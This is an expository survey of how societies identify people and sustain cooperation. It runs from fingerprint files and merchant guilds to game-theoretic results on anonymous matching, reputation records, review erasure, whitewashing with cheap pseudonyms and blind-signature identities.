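Fixed surnames made it easier to follow a person through official records. Without one, the same man might be John the miller in one village and John, William's son, in another. In England, hereditary surnames spread gradually during the later Middle Ages, but some governments imposed them by decree. The Habsburg emperor Joseph II ordered Jews in his lands to take permanent family names in 1787. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines had officials assign surnames from a printed catalogue of about 60,000. Turkey required all citizens to take surnames in 1934.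 Governments wanted fixed names to tax and conscript people as well as to punish them.

Registers gave officials something to check a name against. English parishes had to record baptisms, marriages and burials from 1538. In France, civil officials took over such records from the Church in 1792, and a 1794 law forbade citizens to use any name other than the one on their birth record. Civil registration began in England and Wales in 1837. But a birth record doesn't show that the person who produces it is the person it names, and an arrested thief could give the name of a dead or absent man.

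Police needed records tied to the body because offenders could give false names. Until 1832, France had branded some convicts, which marked them as offenders for life. Later in the century police had photographs, but if a man gave a false name, a clerk might have to look through thousands of pictures to find him. Alphonse Bertillon, a clerk at the Paris police headquarters, solved this problem in the early 1880s by filing prisoners under their measurements, such as the length of the head and of the left middle finger. Sorting five measurements into small, medium and large gives 243 groups, so a clerk could search only a small part of the collection. Bertillon's method identified 49 repeat offenders in 1883 and 241 in 1884. Identification mattered more from 1885, when France began sending some repeat offenders to penal colonies for life.

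However, two officers could measure the same man differently and then look for him in the wrong group. Fingerprints avoided this problem and needed only ink and paper. The scientist Francis Galton published evidence in 1892 that fingerprints stay the same throughout life, but police still needed a way to find a matching set among thousands. In Bengal, Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose helped the police chief Edward Henry develop a classification with 1,024 main groups. British India adopted it in 1897, and Scotland Yard followed in 1901. From then on, if police arrested a convict who had changed his name, they could find his old record by searching the files for his prints. They could not use the files to identify someone whose prints they had never taken.

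### Holding the enforcer to its promises

A government that can find people and take their property can use the same power against those who have done nothing wrong. Medieval merchants faced this danger when they traded abroad. In about 1241, in the English port of Boston, a Flemish merchant accused an English trader of failing to repay a loan. English merchants responded by beating and robbing the Flemings in the town. A ruler might promise foreign merchants safety to attract their trade, then fail to protect them or rob them himself once they had arrived. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds made rulers' promises of safety believable.

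A chapter of Greif's later book, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, explains why a single merchant's boycott would not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ is 0.9 and a ruler could seize goods worth 20 from any merchant. When few merchants come, each adds 5 a year to the ruler's revenue. Losing one would cost the ruler future revenue worth 45, so he does better not to rob him. As trade grows, each additional merchant adds less revenue. Once an extra merchant adds only 1 a year, losing him costs 9, and the ruler does better to rob him. The merchants are safe if robbing one would make them all leave.

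But an embargo makes the few merchants who ignore it more valuable to the ruler. He has good reason to treat them well, so they can safely trade with him and the embargo may collapse. Greif concludes that a guild had to be able to punish its own members as well as coordinate them. In about 1050 the ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders a tariff of 10 per cent instead of the 5 per cent that Islamic law specified. They sent their goods to Tunisia, and he removed the extra charge after a year. They managed this without a formal guild, but the higher tariff applied to all of them, and merchants have less reason to join a boycott when a ruler robs only a few.

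Some merchant organisations punished members that refused to join embargoes. In 1284 a group of German trading towns cut off grain to Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship. Bremen refused to join the embargo, so the other towns excluded it from their trading privileges. von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, object that guilds needed to restrict their membership but did not need to punish members for breaking embargoes. If they are right, Bremen's exclusion shows that such punishment happened, but not that embargoes depended on it.

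Lenders to the English Crown faced a similar danger. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments on more than £1 million of debt, and his creditors could not seize the royal treasury. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the revolution of 1688 made the Crown's promises credible. The monarch now needed Parliament's consent to tax and borrow. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay interest, and many of its members belonged to the class that lent the money. Parliament had also just replaced one king, so ignoring it was a serious risk for the next. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate the government paid fell from as much as 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent by the 1730s.

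The main objection is that interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution, as Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh showed in 2006. Rates rose in wartime and moved with Dutch rates, so peace and cheaper credit across Europe could explain much of the later fall. The growth of the debt is better evidence for North and Weingast, because lenders needed some trust in the government to advance such large sums during a war. But the war also made the government far more eager to borrow, so we cannot tell from the debt's growth how much trust the new constitution added.

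A parliament or a guild can restrain a ruler from taking too much, but enforcers may also do too little, because punishing people takes resources and is often unpleasant. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, work out how much cooperation a community can support when cooperation resumes only if the enforcer punishes the cheat, as in the arrangement from the first section. In their basic model, each of k producers chooses how much effort to make, and the effort benefits everyone else. One enforcer produces nothing, but can take a loss of y to inflict a loss of g(y) on a producer who shirks. If the enforcer doesn't punish the shirker, nobody cooperates again.

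Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 10, δ is 0.9 and each producer's effort is worth 2 a season to everyone else. The enforcer gains 20 a season from cooperation, so future cooperation is worth 20 × 0.9/0.1 = 180 to him, and he would spend up to that much to punish one shirker. If each coin he spends costs the shirker at least one coin, this threat can sustain effort that costs a producer up to 180 a season. Without an enforcer, producers can only threaten to stop cooperating. A shirker would then lose 20 a season from the next season on but save the cost of his own effort every season, so this threat can sustain effort that costs at most 18 a season.

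Adding a boycott to the threat of punishment can weaken the total threat, because when other producers boycott the shirker by working less, the enforcer gets less in return for punishing him. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that this happens when an extra coin spent on punishment always costs the shirker at least one coin. When punishment is less effective than that, the best arrangement can combine it with a boycott. In the best arrangement, enforcers also punish each offence only once, because someone who expects repeated punishment has less reason to start cooperating again.

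The model mostly leaves out enforcers who use their power to extort, though Acemoglu and Wolitzky regard extortion as an important problem in practice. In its basic form, it also assumes that everyone can see whether the enforcer did his job. In a later model of theirs, which Wolitzky summarises, elites who are partly above the law may choose to be subject to it, because ordinary people then expect more cooperation from them and cooperate more in return. Elites gain less from this choice when the state has more power to punish ordinary people, which can make them less willing to accept legal equality.

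In a democracy, voters can also punish an enforcer who fails them. Drago, Galbiati and Sobbrio (2020), in *The Political Cost of Being Soft on Crime*, concluded that Italians based their votes on the observed effects of the 2006 pardon. But newspapers were more likely to report a crime if it involved someone the pardon had freed, so voters' view of the policy depended partly on which crimes they heard about.

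## Can a large group cooperate when nobody knows who is who?

Bertillon's clerks, the judge at the fair and the merchants who shunned Abūn could punish a cheat because they could tell him from other people. Economists have studied groups in which nobody can identify a cheat. In the standard model, called random matching without names, N players split into pairs at random in each round, and each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma once. A player sees what the current partner does, but doesn't learn who the partner is or what happens in other pairs. An example would be a market where 1,000 traders wear masks and each deals with a random stranger every day.

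A victim in this market cannot avoid the cheat later or warn anyone about him. In the 1990s the economists Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed that such a market can still stay honest if its members threaten to punish everybody.

### How one defection spreads

Under Kandori's "contagion" strategy, each player cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against everyone. Suppose one trader cheats on Monday and keeps cheating. His victim starts cheating on Tuesday, when the two of them probably meet two honest partners, so four traders cheat on Wednesday and eight on Thursday. The number roughly doubles each day until cheaters begin to meet one another. In a market of 1,000, almost everyone is cheating after about 13 days, and the original cheater gets nothing from any deal.

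The threat of contagion deters a trader from cheating if the breakdown reaches him soon enough. Suppose honest trade earns 1 a day and cheating an honest partner earns 2 (g = 1). With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, honest trade is worth 100 in total, while a trader who cheats every day can expect about 18 before the market collapses. At δ = 0.9, honest trade is worth only 10 and cheating about 13, so the threat doesn't deter him.

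Group size matters little. Because the number of cheats doubles daily, a market twice as large takes only about a day longer to break down. With a million traders and δ = 0.99, cheating is worth about 36, still far less than 100. In general, the number of rounds until breakdown grows with log N, and a player cares about roughly the next 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Wolitzky explains that contagion deters cheating when the first number is small relative to the second, so (1 − δ) log N must be small.

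The victims must also want to carry out the threat. A patient trader who meets the market's first cheat may prefer to keep cooperating for a while, because defecting would speed up a collapse that hurts him too. Ellison dealt with this by making the punishment milder. In one version, a random public signal, such as a coin toss, occasionally restarts cooperation. The restarts come just often enough that a trader in an honest market is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Defecting becomes more attractive as more of the others defect, so a trader who has seen someone defect prefers to defect too.

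This reasoning depends on the prisoner's dilemma, where a player always does better in the current round by defecting. A shopper who has bought one bad product still gains by buying from the next seller, who is probably honest, so shoppers would keep buying and the punishment would not spread. Later theorists found strategies that sustain cooperation in such games, but these strategies are much more complicated.

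Contagion also punishes innocent people, and a single mistake can set it off, as Kandori acknowledged. Ellison showed that his milder version can survive mistakes if they are rare enough for the size of the group. But he thought a player who always defected would be a harder problem. One such person would make cooperation collapse however well everyone else behaved, and a large group probably contains at least one.

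### A few habitual cheats

In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved that no other strategy solves this problem in a large enough group. In their model, each player independently has a small chance, ε, of being a habitual cheat who always defects. The rest are rational and care only about their own payoffs. As the group grows, the average payoff in every equilibrium falls towards what players would get if everybody always defected, however patient they are. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Economists call this result an anti-folk theorem because it contrasts with folk theorems, which show that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including cooperation.

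The proof compares a rational trader's equilibrium strategy with cheating every day. Take a market of 10,000 in which each trader has a 1 per cent chance of being a habitual cheat. The expected number of habitual cheats is 100, but the actual number typically differs by about ten. If there are 100 and a rational trader starts cheating every day too, the others can't distinguish this from a market with 101 habitual cheats, which is about as likely as one with 100. Any strategy that reacted strongly to one extra cheat would therefore react just as strongly to chance variation in the number of cheats. So by cheating, the trader barely changes how much cooperation she can expect from others, and each time she cheats instead of cooperating she gains at least the smaller of g and ℓ. She will follow her equilibrium strategy only if it already involves cheating almost all the time.

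An earlier draft gives a simple formula for the limit. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, show that a rational player's average payoff is at most

(1 + g)/(the smaller of g and ℓ) × Δ,

where Δ measures how far one extra habitual cheat shifts the odds. When the chances are independent, Δ is roughly the probability of the single most likely number of cheats. In the market of 10,000 that is about 0.04. With g = ℓ = 1, the average payoff is then at most 0.08, compared with 1 if everyone cooperated. With a million traders it is at most 0.008.

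The collapse comes from uncertainty about the number of habitual cheats. If everyone knew that there were exactly 100, traders could eventually detect an extra one from the amount of cheating and punish it. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that very patient traders could then cooperate, but they have not proved it. The theorem holds even if everyone can see every deal, as long as traders must treat all partners alike, because they can then punish a cheat only by punishing the whole market.

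The theorem allows for cooperation in small groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate the best size for a group of very patient players who use contagion, assuming that the gains from trade grow in proportion to its size. A smaller group is less likely to include a habitual cheat but has less to trade. The best size is about 1/ε, or 100 traders if each has a 1 per cent chance of being a habitual cheat. A group of that size has only a 37 per cent chance of containing no habitual cheats, and even one eventually causes cooperation to collapse.

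### Names without gossip

Now suppose the traders take off their masks and can recognise everyone they have dealt with. If the same pairs meet often, this is enough to sustain cooperation. Each trader can stop cooperating only with those who have cheated him, as the two merchants did in the first section, so habitual cheats do not damage dealings between other traders.

But a given pair meets only about once every N rounds, so punishment by the victim alone works only if (1 − δ)N is small. In a market of 10,000 traders who each make one deal a day, the same two people meet about once every 27 years. A cheat has little to fear from a victim he won't see again for decades, so other traders would have to punish him.

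Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, prove that cooperation collapses in this case too if traders cannot talk. The group again contains a few habitual cheats, so punishing everyone is useless, and traders need to learn who the cheats are. Without talk, they can learn only from how their partners behave, and each deal gives them one bit of information, whether the partner cooperated or defected. The number of bits needed to keep track of N people grows in proportion to N, and so does the number of rounds. If δ is 0.999, traders care about roughly the next 1,000 rounds, so in a group of 10,000 people, information arrives too slowly to make anyone cooperate.

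The proof shows that one person's character can have only a limited effect on what others observe. In a group of N people, the average effect after k yes-or-no observations is at most proportional to √(k/N), so it stays small until k is comparable with N. Wolitzky notes that cooperation still collapses if each trader also sees the latest actions of, for example, ten people chosen at random, because ten extra bits of information a round are negligible in a large enough group.

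### Why gossip helps

A conversation can convey far more than one bit. In the simplest scheme that Sugaya and Wolitzky describe, each trader keeps a blacklist of people who have cheated an honest partner. Before each deal, the two partners share their lists. Each then defects if the other is on their list and cooperates otherwise.

Even if a cheat hides what he did, his victim tells her next partner, and each of them then tells another. The number of people who know roughly doubles each round, as it does under contagion, so the number of rounds before nearly everyone knows grows with log N. Cooperation is therefore possible when (1 − δ) log N is small. For 10,000 traders and δ = 0.999, that figure is about 0.009, while (1 − δ)N is 10.

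Gossip spreads news of a cheat no faster than contagion does, but it also names him, so everybody else can go on trading. This requires detailed conversations. If pairs rarely meet, the number of different messages a trader can send must grow exponentially with the size of the group, N. That is enough messages to convey a good-or-bad verdict on a fixed share of the members. Verdicts on all members of a group of 10,000 would take 10,000 bits, which is little more than a kilobyte in a database but a lot for two merchants to exchange before a deal.

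The blacklist scheme is only an approximate equilibrium. A trader may learn, through very bad luck, that almost everyone in the market is a habitual cheat. She then has hardly any future cooperation to protect and does better by cheating the few honest traders she meets. Traders who merely suspect that others have reached this conclusion may also stop cooperating. Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct an exact equilibrium, in which players cooperate only after learning that enough of the group is rational, but its strategies are far more complicated than a blacklist.

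The 2020 version of their proof assumes that habitual cheats lie only when it benefits them, so it doesn't cover someone who spreads false accusations just to do harm. Ordinary traders may also lie or keep quiet. *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2021) finds that if both sides of a deal can gain by cheating, traders have an incentive to report cheats truthfully only when the volume of trade is low. This limit doesn't apply if only one side can gain by cheating. A market may therefore get more honest reports by making buyers pay first, so that only sellers can cheat.

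### Names that anyone can borrow

Blacklists are of little use if a cheat can give a false name. Deb (2008), in *Cooperation and Community Responsibility*, studies what a group can achieve when nobody can verify names. Her model has two communities of equal size, such as buyers and sellers. In each round, every buyer is matched with a random seller, and the two announce their names, truthfully or not, before they trade. They cannot communicate anything else.

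Deb proves a folk theorem for this setting. If players are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any feasible average payoffs that are higher than the other side could force on them. This holds for any two-player game, including the prisoner's dilemma. Her proof relies on what she calls signatures. *Cooperation and Community Responsibility*, in its published version (Deb 2020), describes these as checking what a partner knows about past transactions.

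In her example, Jack and Jill belong to different communities and interact in repeating cycles. At the first meeting of a cycle, each chooses an action partly at random. At the second, each must choose an action that depends on what both did at the first. Nobody else saw the first meeting, so the right action works like a password. An impostor using Jack's name may face Jill at the second meeting and choose the wrong action.

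Jill then knows that something is wrong, but not who is to blame. The man in front of her may be an impostor, or he may be the real Jack and an impostor may have taken his place last time. She therefore holds the whole other community responsible, and is very likely to treat each member less generously from the start of her next cycle with them. Deb designs the strategies so that Jill loses nothing by doing this. The idea is named after the medieval system in which towns answered for their merchants' debts, but Jill acts alone and tells nobody. An impostor suffers only in his own later dealings with her, so the threat deters him only if he is patient enough to care about a loss that could be far off.

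Deb's theorem is compatible with the collapse of large anonymous groups because it rests on assumptions that Sugaya and Wolitzky drop. In her model, every player is rational and everyone knows it. She also fixes the size of the communities first and then makes the players as patient as that size requires. Sugaya and Wolitzky allow for habitual cheats and let the group grow, and their anonymous players cannot announce names. Neither result shows whether cooperation would survive in a large community with unverifiable names and a few habitual cheats. Members who ignored the passwords could keep provoking punishment of everyone around them.

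### What a record has to show

In an online market with millions of users, a cheat may never again meet his victim or anyone who has heard from her, so contagion and gossip between partners reach him too late. Wolitzky treats such populations as infinite. Strangers can still cooperate if each can see the other's record before they deal, but the record's contents matter. A first-order record depends only on what the agent did, while a second-order record also depends on what the partner did to the agent in the same deal.

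Second-order records are enough for a folk theorem, and the proof uses a simple rule about good standing. In the prisoner's dilemma it works as follows:

- Everyone starts with a good record.
- Two players with good records cooperate. In any other pair, both defect.
- A player keeps a good record as long as every past deal ended with both cooperating or both defecting. After any other outcome, the record is bad for ever.

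Honesty is then worthwhile when δ ≥ g/(1 + g), the same threshold as for two merchants who trade with each other every season, although here no two people ever meet twice. The rule also gives players a reason to punish, because someone who cooperated with a player in bad standing would lose both ℓ in that deal and their own good record.

This version of the rule is crude, since an honest player whose partner cheats also ends up with a bad record. That does no harm while everyone follows the rule, but it would if people made mistakes. Wolitzky reports that other strategies with second-order records can sustain cooperation when mistakes are rare and players live long enough.

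A first-order record shows that a trader defected, but not whether his partner deserved it. Let R be the future benefit of having a cooperative act on the record instead of a defection. A trader will cooperate with an honest partner only if R is at least g, the extra profit from cheating. He will defect against a cheat, as the punishment requires, only if R is at most ℓ, the loss from cooperating with someone who defects. No R can meet both conditions if g is greater than ℓ, for example if g is 2 and ℓ is 1.5. The only strict equilibrium, in which any departure makes a player worse off, is then for everyone always to defect. When g is less than ℓ, first-order records can support cooperation, but only under narrower conditions if players sometimes make mistakes.

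The problem mostly disappears if traders can refuse to deal. Suppose a refusal gives both sides a payoff between 0 and 1. A trader who expects honest treatment then has no wish to refuse, so the record can list only acts of cheating and need not distinguish fair refusals from unfair ones. This may be why a list of complaints against a seller is often useful, since shoppers punish by going elsewhere.

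More information can also make a record work worse. The economists V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas studied lenders who see exactly what a borrower did in each of the last T periods. If he last defaulted T periods ago, the default is about to drop off his record, so he has as much to lose as a borrower with a clean record, and lenders will lend to him. The punishment therefore lasts only T − 1 periods, and the same reasoning then shortens it to T − 2, and so on until there is no punishment left. Lending can survive if the record shows only whether the borrower defaulted at any time in the last T periods, because lenders can no longer tell which defaults are about to drop off.

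### Records with missing entries

These results assume that nobody can tamper with the record. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, lets players erase entries, much as a restaurant might pay an unhappy customer to take down a review. After each deal, a player sees the new entry about his own conduct and decides whether to keep it. He can therefore erase a bad entry and keep all his good ones, unlike someone who escapes a bad record by taking a new name.

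Pei's main result is another anti-folk theorem. Players who live long enough almost always defect, however patient they are. A player who can erase the latest entry in his record can always keep the record he already has, so his prospects never get worse. He will cooperate only if doing so improves his prospects by at least as much as he gives up. But even the best possible record has a limited value, and once his own record is worth nearly that much, he has no reason to cooperate again. This limits how many times he will ever cooperate, so the longer he lives, the smaller the share of his deals in which he cooperates.

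To state this precisely, Pei separates two things that δ usually combines. Let s be the chance that a player survives to the next round, and b the weight that a survivor puts on it, so that δ = sb. In the prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1, the share of deals in which players cooperate is at most

3δ(1 − s)/(1 − δ).

If b is 0.95 and players live for 1,000 rounds on average, they cooperate in at most about 6 per cent of their deals. If the average is 10,000 rounds, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. In the earlier models, by contrast, a longer future made honesty easier to sustain.

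Players with very short lives don't cooperate either, because they have too little future to protect. Between these extremes, Pei finds some cooperation when b is high and g is greater than ℓ. New players are juniors, and a junior who has cooperated once becomes a senior. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, while seniors defect against everyone. A junior who cooperates accepts a loss now for the chance to exploit other juniors later. If players live too long, there are too many seniors and too few juniors to exploit, so becoming a senior no longer makes up for the loss.

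Even this arrangement fails when records are first-order and g is no greater than ℓ. Pei shows that players then do not cooperate in any equilibrium that would survive small private differences in their payoffs. This is the reverse of the result for records that nobody can erase, which allow cooperation only if g is no greater than ℓ.

The main theorem still holds if erasing an entry costs a little, such as a $10 gift card for the reviewer, and if players can also invent entries. It requires that partners cannot see how long a player has been in the market or how many deals he has made. Pei argues that this fits Yelp, which shows how many reviews a restaurant has but not how many people have eaten there, so customers cannot tell when a review is missing. If a platform also published the number of completed deals, customers could see that entries were missing, and the theorem would not apply.

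## What does it cost a community when a bad name can be dropped for a new one?

An identifier is the name, account or key under which others know an agent. Whitewashing means dropping an identifier with a bad record and returning under a new one. Even a complete and honest record does not deter a cheat who can do this. In eBay's early years, a seller's feedback followed him if he changed his user name through the site, but he could get a free email address and register again with no history.

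Whitewashing, or replacing a bad name with a new one, limits every punishment that relies on a record of past behavior. If a community treats known cheats worse than newcomers, a cheat can take a new name and be treated as a newcomer. So he can lose at most the difference between a good member's position and a newcomer's, plus the cost of the new name. If names are free and newcomers do as well as good members, he loses nothing.

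Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite a newspaper report about a woman who faked illnesses in online support groups. When an eating-disorder group found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and when last heard of, she was telling people she was dying of AIDS. After a different impostor deceived a group for parents of premature babies, its members agreed to prove that they were parents. The suspicion put off some innocent newcomers. Friedman and Resnick use a model to measure how much suspicion of newcomers a community needs.

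### Punishing one cheat, or everyone

In the model, players pair off at random each period for a prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1. Two cooperators get 1 each, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the victim with −1. At the end of each period a share α of the players leave, for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of newcomers arrive. Players don't know when they will leave. The chance of staying, 1 − α, serves as the discount factor, and if α is 0.1 a player stays for ten periods on average. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but cannot tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name. Players also make occasional mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key.

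If names are fixed, a mild rule can sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last period, and defect for one period against anyone who broke it. A cheat gains 1 now, but if he is still playing next period he gets −1 instead of 1, so at α = 0.1 his expected loss is 1.8. Because the punishment is short, mistakes do little damage, and the average payoff is close to 1.

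This rule fails when people can change names at will. A cheat can take a new name before anyone punishes him and meet another partner who trusts newcomers, so he can earn 2 every period.

The players could instead punish everybody, by all defecting forever once anyone defects. A cheat then gains nothing from a new name. If nobody ever makes a mistake, this threat keeps everyone cooperating as long as α is no more than 1/2. But a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. Making the punishment temporary doesn't help in a large group. If 10,000 players each make a mistake once in 1,000 periods, there are about ten mistakes every period, so the punishment never stops. Friedman and Resnick add that if one malicious act could bring down a community, somebody would probably do it for fun.

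### Newcomers who pay dues

The rule that works best makes newcomers pay dues by letting veterans sometimes cheat them. Two veterans cooperate, as do two newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates, but the veteran cheats if dues are being collected that period. Dues are collected when a public random signal comes up, which happens with probability q. A veteran who collects them stays in good standing. Any player who breaks the rules, even by mistake, does best to take a new name and pay dues again.

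In a very large group with very rare mistakes, it is easy to calculate how high q must be. A player who cheats when he should cooperate gains 1, whatever his partner does. With probability 1 − α he is still there next period, but as a newcomer. If veterans are collecting dues, his new name then costs him

- 2 if he meets a veteran (probability 1 − α), because he gets −1 instead of 1;
- 1 if he meets a newcomer (probability α), because he gets 1 but could have collected dues and got 2.

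After that period he is a veteran again and loses nothing more. His expected loss is therefore

(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = q(1 − α)(2 − α).

Cheating does not pay if this is at least 1, so the smallest q that deters it is

q = 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

Dues also reduce what the group earns. When a veteran cheats a newcomer, the pair get 1 between them instead of 2. The average payoff is therefore 1 minus the share of players who cheat in a period. A player cheats if he is a veteran, meets a newcomer and the signal calls for dues, which has probability (1 − α) × α × q. This equals α/(2 − α), so the average payoff is

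1 − α/(2 − α).

With fixed names it would be 1.

| Share replaced each period (α) | Chance that a veteran cheats a newcomer (q) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.508 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.585 | 0.947 |
| 0.2 | 0.694 | 0.889 |

Over their whole time in the community, each player loses 1/(2 − α), or roughly half, of one period's profit from cooperation. This is a small loss for someone who stays for 100 periods, so the community's loss depends mainly on turnover. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004), in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, similarly found that penalizing all newcomers to file-sharing networks did serious damage only when turnover was high.

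The burden on people who want only one deal is heavier than the averages suggest. At α = 0.1, a newcomer's first period is worth about −0.05, so someone who knew he would leave after one period would do better not to join. The model has no such people, because its players never know when they will leave.

Real communities collect dues from newcomers in several ways. An eBay seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer at once. New sellers may have to accept lower prices. When strangers trade cards for the game Magic by post, the one without a reputation sends his card first and risks getting nothing back. All these customs depend on records of good conduct, which the judge in the model of the Champagne fairs did not keep.

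A longer membership helps here, unlike in Pei's model, because a member who takes a new name loses his good entries along with the bad ones. He therefore always has something to lose if veterans are better off than newcomers.

### Why no other rule does much better

Mistreating every newcomer to deter a few cheats seems wasteful. The group could impose dues only if somebody cheated in the previous period, but in a large group somebody defects by mistake almost every period, so newcomers would nearly always face dues. It could instead raise the dues after periods with more cheating. But one deliberate defection is hard to tell from chance variation in the number of mistakes, as in Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem about habitual cheats, so defecting barely changes the dues that a cheat can expect when returning under a new name.

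A cheat who returns under a new name can expect roughly what any newcomer gets, so in every equilibrium newcomers must be worse off than veterans by enough to deter cheating. Having veterans cheat newcomers achieves this with the smallest loss in total payoff. Each defection lowers the newcomer's payoff by 2 and raises the veteran's by 1, which widens the gap by 3 while the total falls by only 1. If newcomers cheat one another, or begin with small deals until they trust each other, the total also falls but veterans gain nothing.

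Friedman and Resnick use these two steps to prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better than dues. Their proof covers groups large enough for mistakes to happen all the time. If most periods passed without a mistake, the threat to punish everyone could still work, as Ellison found for groups whose members have no names.

### How kind can a community be to strangers?

Friedman and Resnick's players calculate the best strategy in advance. Other researchers have studied what happens when people adopt strategies that seem to be doing well. Much of this work concerns peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers send files directly to one another. Feldman and Chuang's 2005 survey, *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, cites measurements showing that about 70 per cent of users of one such network, Gnutella, shared no files in 2000, and 85 per cent shared none in 2005.

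The same two researchers modelled whitewashing as a contest between strategies in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (2005). In each round, users pair off at random and one of them can help the other. The helper loses c and the recipient gains b, which is more than c. Users have a good score if they helped the last time they could, and a bad score if they refused. Discriminators help users with good scores, and help strangers with probability p. Whitewashers never help and keep changing their names, so they are always strangers. Strategies that earn more become more common in the next generation.

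Discriminators can drive out whitewashers only if p is below 1/2, and even then they may lose. If p is 0, discriminators always win because nobody helps a whitewasher. But a low p also hurts the discriminators once the whitewashers have gone. Their average payoff is then p(b − c)/2, so at p = 0.4 they get only 40 per cent of what they would get by always helping.

This loss is much larger than the 5 per cent in Friedman and Resnick's example, mainly because the scores are first-order records. Discriminators who refuse to help a stranger get a bad score, and others then refuse to help them. Friedman and Resnick's veterans keep their good standing when they cheat newcomers, because everyone can see that the rule called for it. The limit of 1/2 depends on how many users start with good scores. If all do, discriminators can sometimes win with a higher p.

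A community can also base its treatment of strangers on how recent strangers behaved. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) describes a scheme in which each user tracks the ratio of help recent strangers have given to help they have received, and helps the next stranger with a probability equal to that ratio. In simulations of a file-sharing network, cooperation failed completely when users helped every stranger. When users shared their records, the adaptive rule did as well as refusing all strangers, until about a tenth of the users were leaving each round. When users knew only about their own dealings, the adaptive rule still worked, but refusing all strangers failed because nobody could get cooperation started.

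The simulations are consistent with Friedman and Resnick's limit, which applies to very large groups of players who calculate their best strategy. The simulated network had 100 users by default, and they chose among a few fixed strategies by copying the ones that seemed to score well. In a much larger network, one more whitewasher would hardly affect how people treat strangers, so each user would have little reason not to whitewash.

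### Charging for a name

A community can also charge for each new name and then treat its owner well. By the inequality in the first section, a player who could gain g by cheating now, but would have to buy another name next period, stays honest if the price C is more than g/δ. Feldman and Chuang derive this condition for players who use tit-for-tat, cooperating with strangers and then copying each partner's last move. When names are free, whitewashers earn the highest possible payoff against these players, 1 + g every round, and spread. A price above g/δ stops them if players are also patient enough to cooperate under permanent names. In Friedman and Resnick's market with α = 0.1, this threshold would be about 1.11, slightly more than one period's profit from cooperation.

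Entry fees can deter whitewashing without necessarily wasting anything, because they only move money. A slow registration process also deters it, but uses up everyone's time. If the operator shares the fees among all members, those who stay for an average length of time get their money back. But people may then stay only to collect the payments, and those who expect to leave early would get back less than they paid.

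If the operator keeps the fees, a single fee may not suit everyone. Friedman and Resnick imagine a market with α = 0.1 in which money matters 100 times less to rich players than to poor ones. A fee must be at least 111 to deter a rich player from cheating, but a poor player expects to gain only 10 in total from honest membership. A fee just under 10 would let poor players in, but it would cost a rich player the equivalent of less than 0.1 each time he cheated for a gain of 1. Dues have the same problem when some players have more to gain than others.

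On many websites, a new name costs roughly as much as getting past account verification. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks the price of fake verifications on more than 500 platforms. Min (2025) reports in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* that some cost as little as 8 cents. A fee that small would deter very few thefts. But a newly verified account has no reputation, so a website can still discourage whitewashing by treating newcomers less favorably until they earn one.

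### One pseudonym per person

Requiring legal names would make whitewashing much harder, but some people, such as members of an AIDS support group, may have good reasons to hide who they are. Friedman and Resnick propose pseudonyms that cannot be replaced. An issuer certifies at most one per person in each "arena", such as a group of related forums, and does not learn which pseudonym belongs to whom.

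The method is called a blind signature, and they explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. Alice writes her new pseudonym on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. She signs the outside with her real name.
2. The issuer checks her signature and makes sure that she has not asked for a pseudonym before. The issuer then signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies this signature onto the letter.
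3. The issuer returns the envelope unopened. Alice takes out the letter and uses it to show that her pseudonym is genuine.

In the electronic version, the pseudonym is a cryptographic key. Alice multiplies it by a random number to hide it from the issuer, then removes that number after the issuer signs. The issuer might still guess which pseudonym is hers if it appears online just after she asked for one, so she should wait a random time before using it.

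The system can be voluntary, because honest people will want a certificate if players defect against anyone without one. The mild one-period punishment then works again, and newcomers need not accept worse treatment at first. The average payoff returns almost to 1, and no fee keeps poor people out. Limiting each person to one pseudonym also makes it harder to pose as several people.

A cheat could still borrow other people's real identities to get more certificates. Each arena must have only one issuer, or its issuers must share their lists of applicants, since otherwise a person could get a pseudonym from each. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the right to be the issuer and auditing the winner.

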